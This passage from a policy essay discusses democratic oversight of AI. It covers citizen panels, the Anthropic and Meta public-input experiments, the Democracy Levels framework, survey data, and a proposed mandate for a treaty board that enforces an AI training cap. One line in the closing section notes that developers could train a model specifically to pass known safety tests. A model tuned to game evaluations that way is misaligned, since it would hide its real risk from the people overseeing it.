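Many democratic theorists would give some of this work to citizens chosen by lot and then briefed. Landa and Pevnick doubt that such panels should make laws on single subjects. A panel on health care cannot tell whether its plan is worth the money, because it has not studied defence or schools, and if each panel works alone, the same group may lose every time. They also criticise the idea that citizens should choose goals and leave the means to officials. Officials can claim to have done as much as possible towards a goal, and citizens would need expertise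 to check. People also disagree about what counts as a means. A legislature told to minimise the loss of innocent life might ban both handguns and abortion, and many voters would say that it had sacrificed things they valued for their own sake.

These are strong objections to letting panels govern, but they are weaker against a panel that sets one published limit, or that reviews a board's work and reports to people with wider responsibilities.

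AI companies have already tried some panels. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used the website Polis to submit 1,127 short statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a set of principles, trained a model on them, and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics. Participants voted without discussing the issues face to face, so the exercise resembled a detailed opinion poll.

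Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a process with more discussion the same year. They brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, gave them background material, and let them talk in small groups and question experts. Majorities accepted chatbots that behave like people, provided that users know they are talking to a chatbot.

Neither company had to do what its participants wanted. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale, the Democracy Levels framework, for measuring how much power an organisation has really given away. The scale draws on the levels engineers use to describe self-driving cars. The last column applies the scale to the limit on risk that an AI treaty might set.

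| Level | Power of the democratic process | Example for a limit on risk |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Officials set the limit |
| L1 | It informs the decision | A panel makes suggestions, and officials use what they like |
| L2 | It writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it by a method fixed in advance | The panel's limit becomes law unless two thirds of governments object |
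| L3 | Its decision is binding within its remit | Governments must adopt the panel's limit if it is feasible |
| L4 | Binding processes begin automatically when a stated condition arises | A new panel meets whenever a model passes a named test |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes | Panels and elected bodies can redesign the review system |

Ovadya and colleagues place both companies' experiments at L1. Anthropic used one clause from the public's principles to train a model that it released. They place Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, at L4 because its rulings regularly bind the company. But they note that the board was not designed to represent the public, so a high level does not make a body democratic. Moving a badly run panel up the scale would also make its mistakes binding. Ovadya and colleagues assess quality separately, by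 asking whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can legally bind itself to the result, and whether the public trusts the process.

They think the case for sharing power is stronger when a decision harms or benefits people who did not make it, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the time and effort of consulting them. Large exceptions to a training cap meet all three conditions, while a routine check on how many operations a company used does not clearly meet any of them.

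### Whom the public wants to decide

Surveys suggest that people want experts involved but do not much trust the most powerful institutions. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 72 per cent of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, more than wanted the government or the companies to do it. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 88 per cent thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of AI products that pose a risk of serious harm.

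Trust in particular governments is lower. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. The median share who trusted the European Union was 53 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. These results are a bad sign for a treaty like MIRI's, whose council would at first consist of the United States and China.

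Survey answers depend on what was asked. Someone who wants independent experts to test a model may not want them to decide whether a new medicine is worth a small chance of disaster. People also tend to answer such questions without much thought, which is one reason to add panels whose members have considered them at length. Still, the surveys are consistent with a division in which independent specialists do the testing and a public authority acts on the results.

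### The technical board against Tucker's tests

The original technical board, which rules on exceptions to the training cap without any appeal, does badly on these tests.

| Tucker's condition | Does the board meet it? |
|---|---|
| A goal the legislature can specify | No. Nobody can check whether the board has reduced the chance of catastrophe by the right amount |
| Stable preferences about a major social cost | Partly. Nearly everybody wants to avoid extinction, but people disagree about what to give up |
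| A problem of commitment | Yes. Each government would be tempted to relax the cap for itself |
| Tools that work, and experts outside | Partly. Counting operations works, but nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and many outside experts work for the companies that the board supervises |
| No big choices about values, gains or power | No. It decides which risks are worth taking and who may own the most capable systems |
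| A legislature able to oversee it | No. There is no assembly, and much of the evidence is secret |
| Esteem for its members | Probably |

Tucker distinguishes agencies that could satisfy his principles after a redesign from those that never could, whose powers belong with politicians. The board falls partly into each group. Governments could redesign its inspections to satisfy the principles, but no redesign would make its exceptions a technical matter. Van Buuren's analysis adds that nobody could correct the worst possible mistake, a failing that Tucker's criteria do not list separately.

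### Rewriting the mandate

A treaty that kept what works in these arrangements might give the board the following mandate:

1. **Task.** The board decides whether a training run or a finished model breaks limits that the signatories have published. It cannot change the limits.
2. **Limits.** Each limit is something outsiders could check, such as a number of operations, or the share of beginners who complete a harmless substitute for a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help.
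3. **Exceptions.** A run above the cap needs a finding by the board that it meets stated safety conditions, and then a vote of an assembly of signatories. Before the vote, the board publishes its estimate of the risk, including any disagreement among its members, and a citizens' panel chosen by lot from several countries hears patients and engineers and makes a recommendation. The assembly must answer it in public.
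4. **Refusals.** When the board restricts a system, it offers more than one safe way to use it wherever it can.
5. **Emergencies.** The board may halt a run at once for up to thirty days. The halt lapses unless the assembly confirms it, and the board can never use emergency powers to loosen a limit.
6. **Members.** They serve staggered eight-year terms, declare their financial interests and pass practical tests, such as finding planted faults in a model. No government appoints more than two of them. The assembly can dismiss a member for misconduct but not for an unwelcome ruling.
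7. **Review.** The board gives reasons for every decision, and developers and affected members of the public can appeal to a court. It releases the evidence after two years unless the court agrees that a particular detail is still dangerous.
8. **Renewal.** The board's mandate ends after five years unless a majority of signatories renews it. The cap stays in force while they decide.

The citizens' panel would work at L1 because it would advise an assembly that also has to weigh other matters. This takes account of Landa and Pevnick's objection to single-subject panels. Governments could raise the level later if the panels worked well. The cap would outlast the board's mandate, so laboratories would have no expiry date to race towards.

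With this mandate, the board would meet Tucker's conditions about goals and oversight for most of its work, and it would no longer make the largest choices about values on its own. Its limits could still fall short, because a model could pass every published test and be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to measure. The assembly would represent governments, some of which do not answer to their people. Van Buuren's point about people who bear a danger without a vote would still apply to countries that had not signed.

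### The price in speed and secrecy

The original board might have answered the drug company in a month. Adding a panel that met over several weekends, an assembly debate and an appeal could extend that to seven months. If the medicine would have saved 1,000 lives a month, the extra review would lead to 6,000 more deaths. Ovadya and colleagues accept that democratic processes can be slow but think investment in better methods could speed them up. Governments could also save time by choosing panel members in advance and sending only large exceptions to a panel. The board could still stop a run within hours, so the delay would mostly affect approvals.

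Fixed limits also lose some of the flexibility that Plato's travelling doctor wanted. If better training methods made the cap too loose, officials could not lower it overnight, as the Director-General in MIRI's proposal could. They would have to halt suspect runs one by one while the assembly debated a change, and they would probably miss some.

Openness also has drawbacks. A company that knows exactly how the board tests models can train its model specifically to pass. Published reasons for a refusal may show attackers how a model helped someone make a virus. Companies may also share less if they expect rivals to read it two years later. The board could publish what it tests for without publishing the questions, and let the court and a few cleared outside scientists see the rest. The public would then have to trust those people about the part nobody else could see, which is Tucker's complaint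 about bank supervisors.
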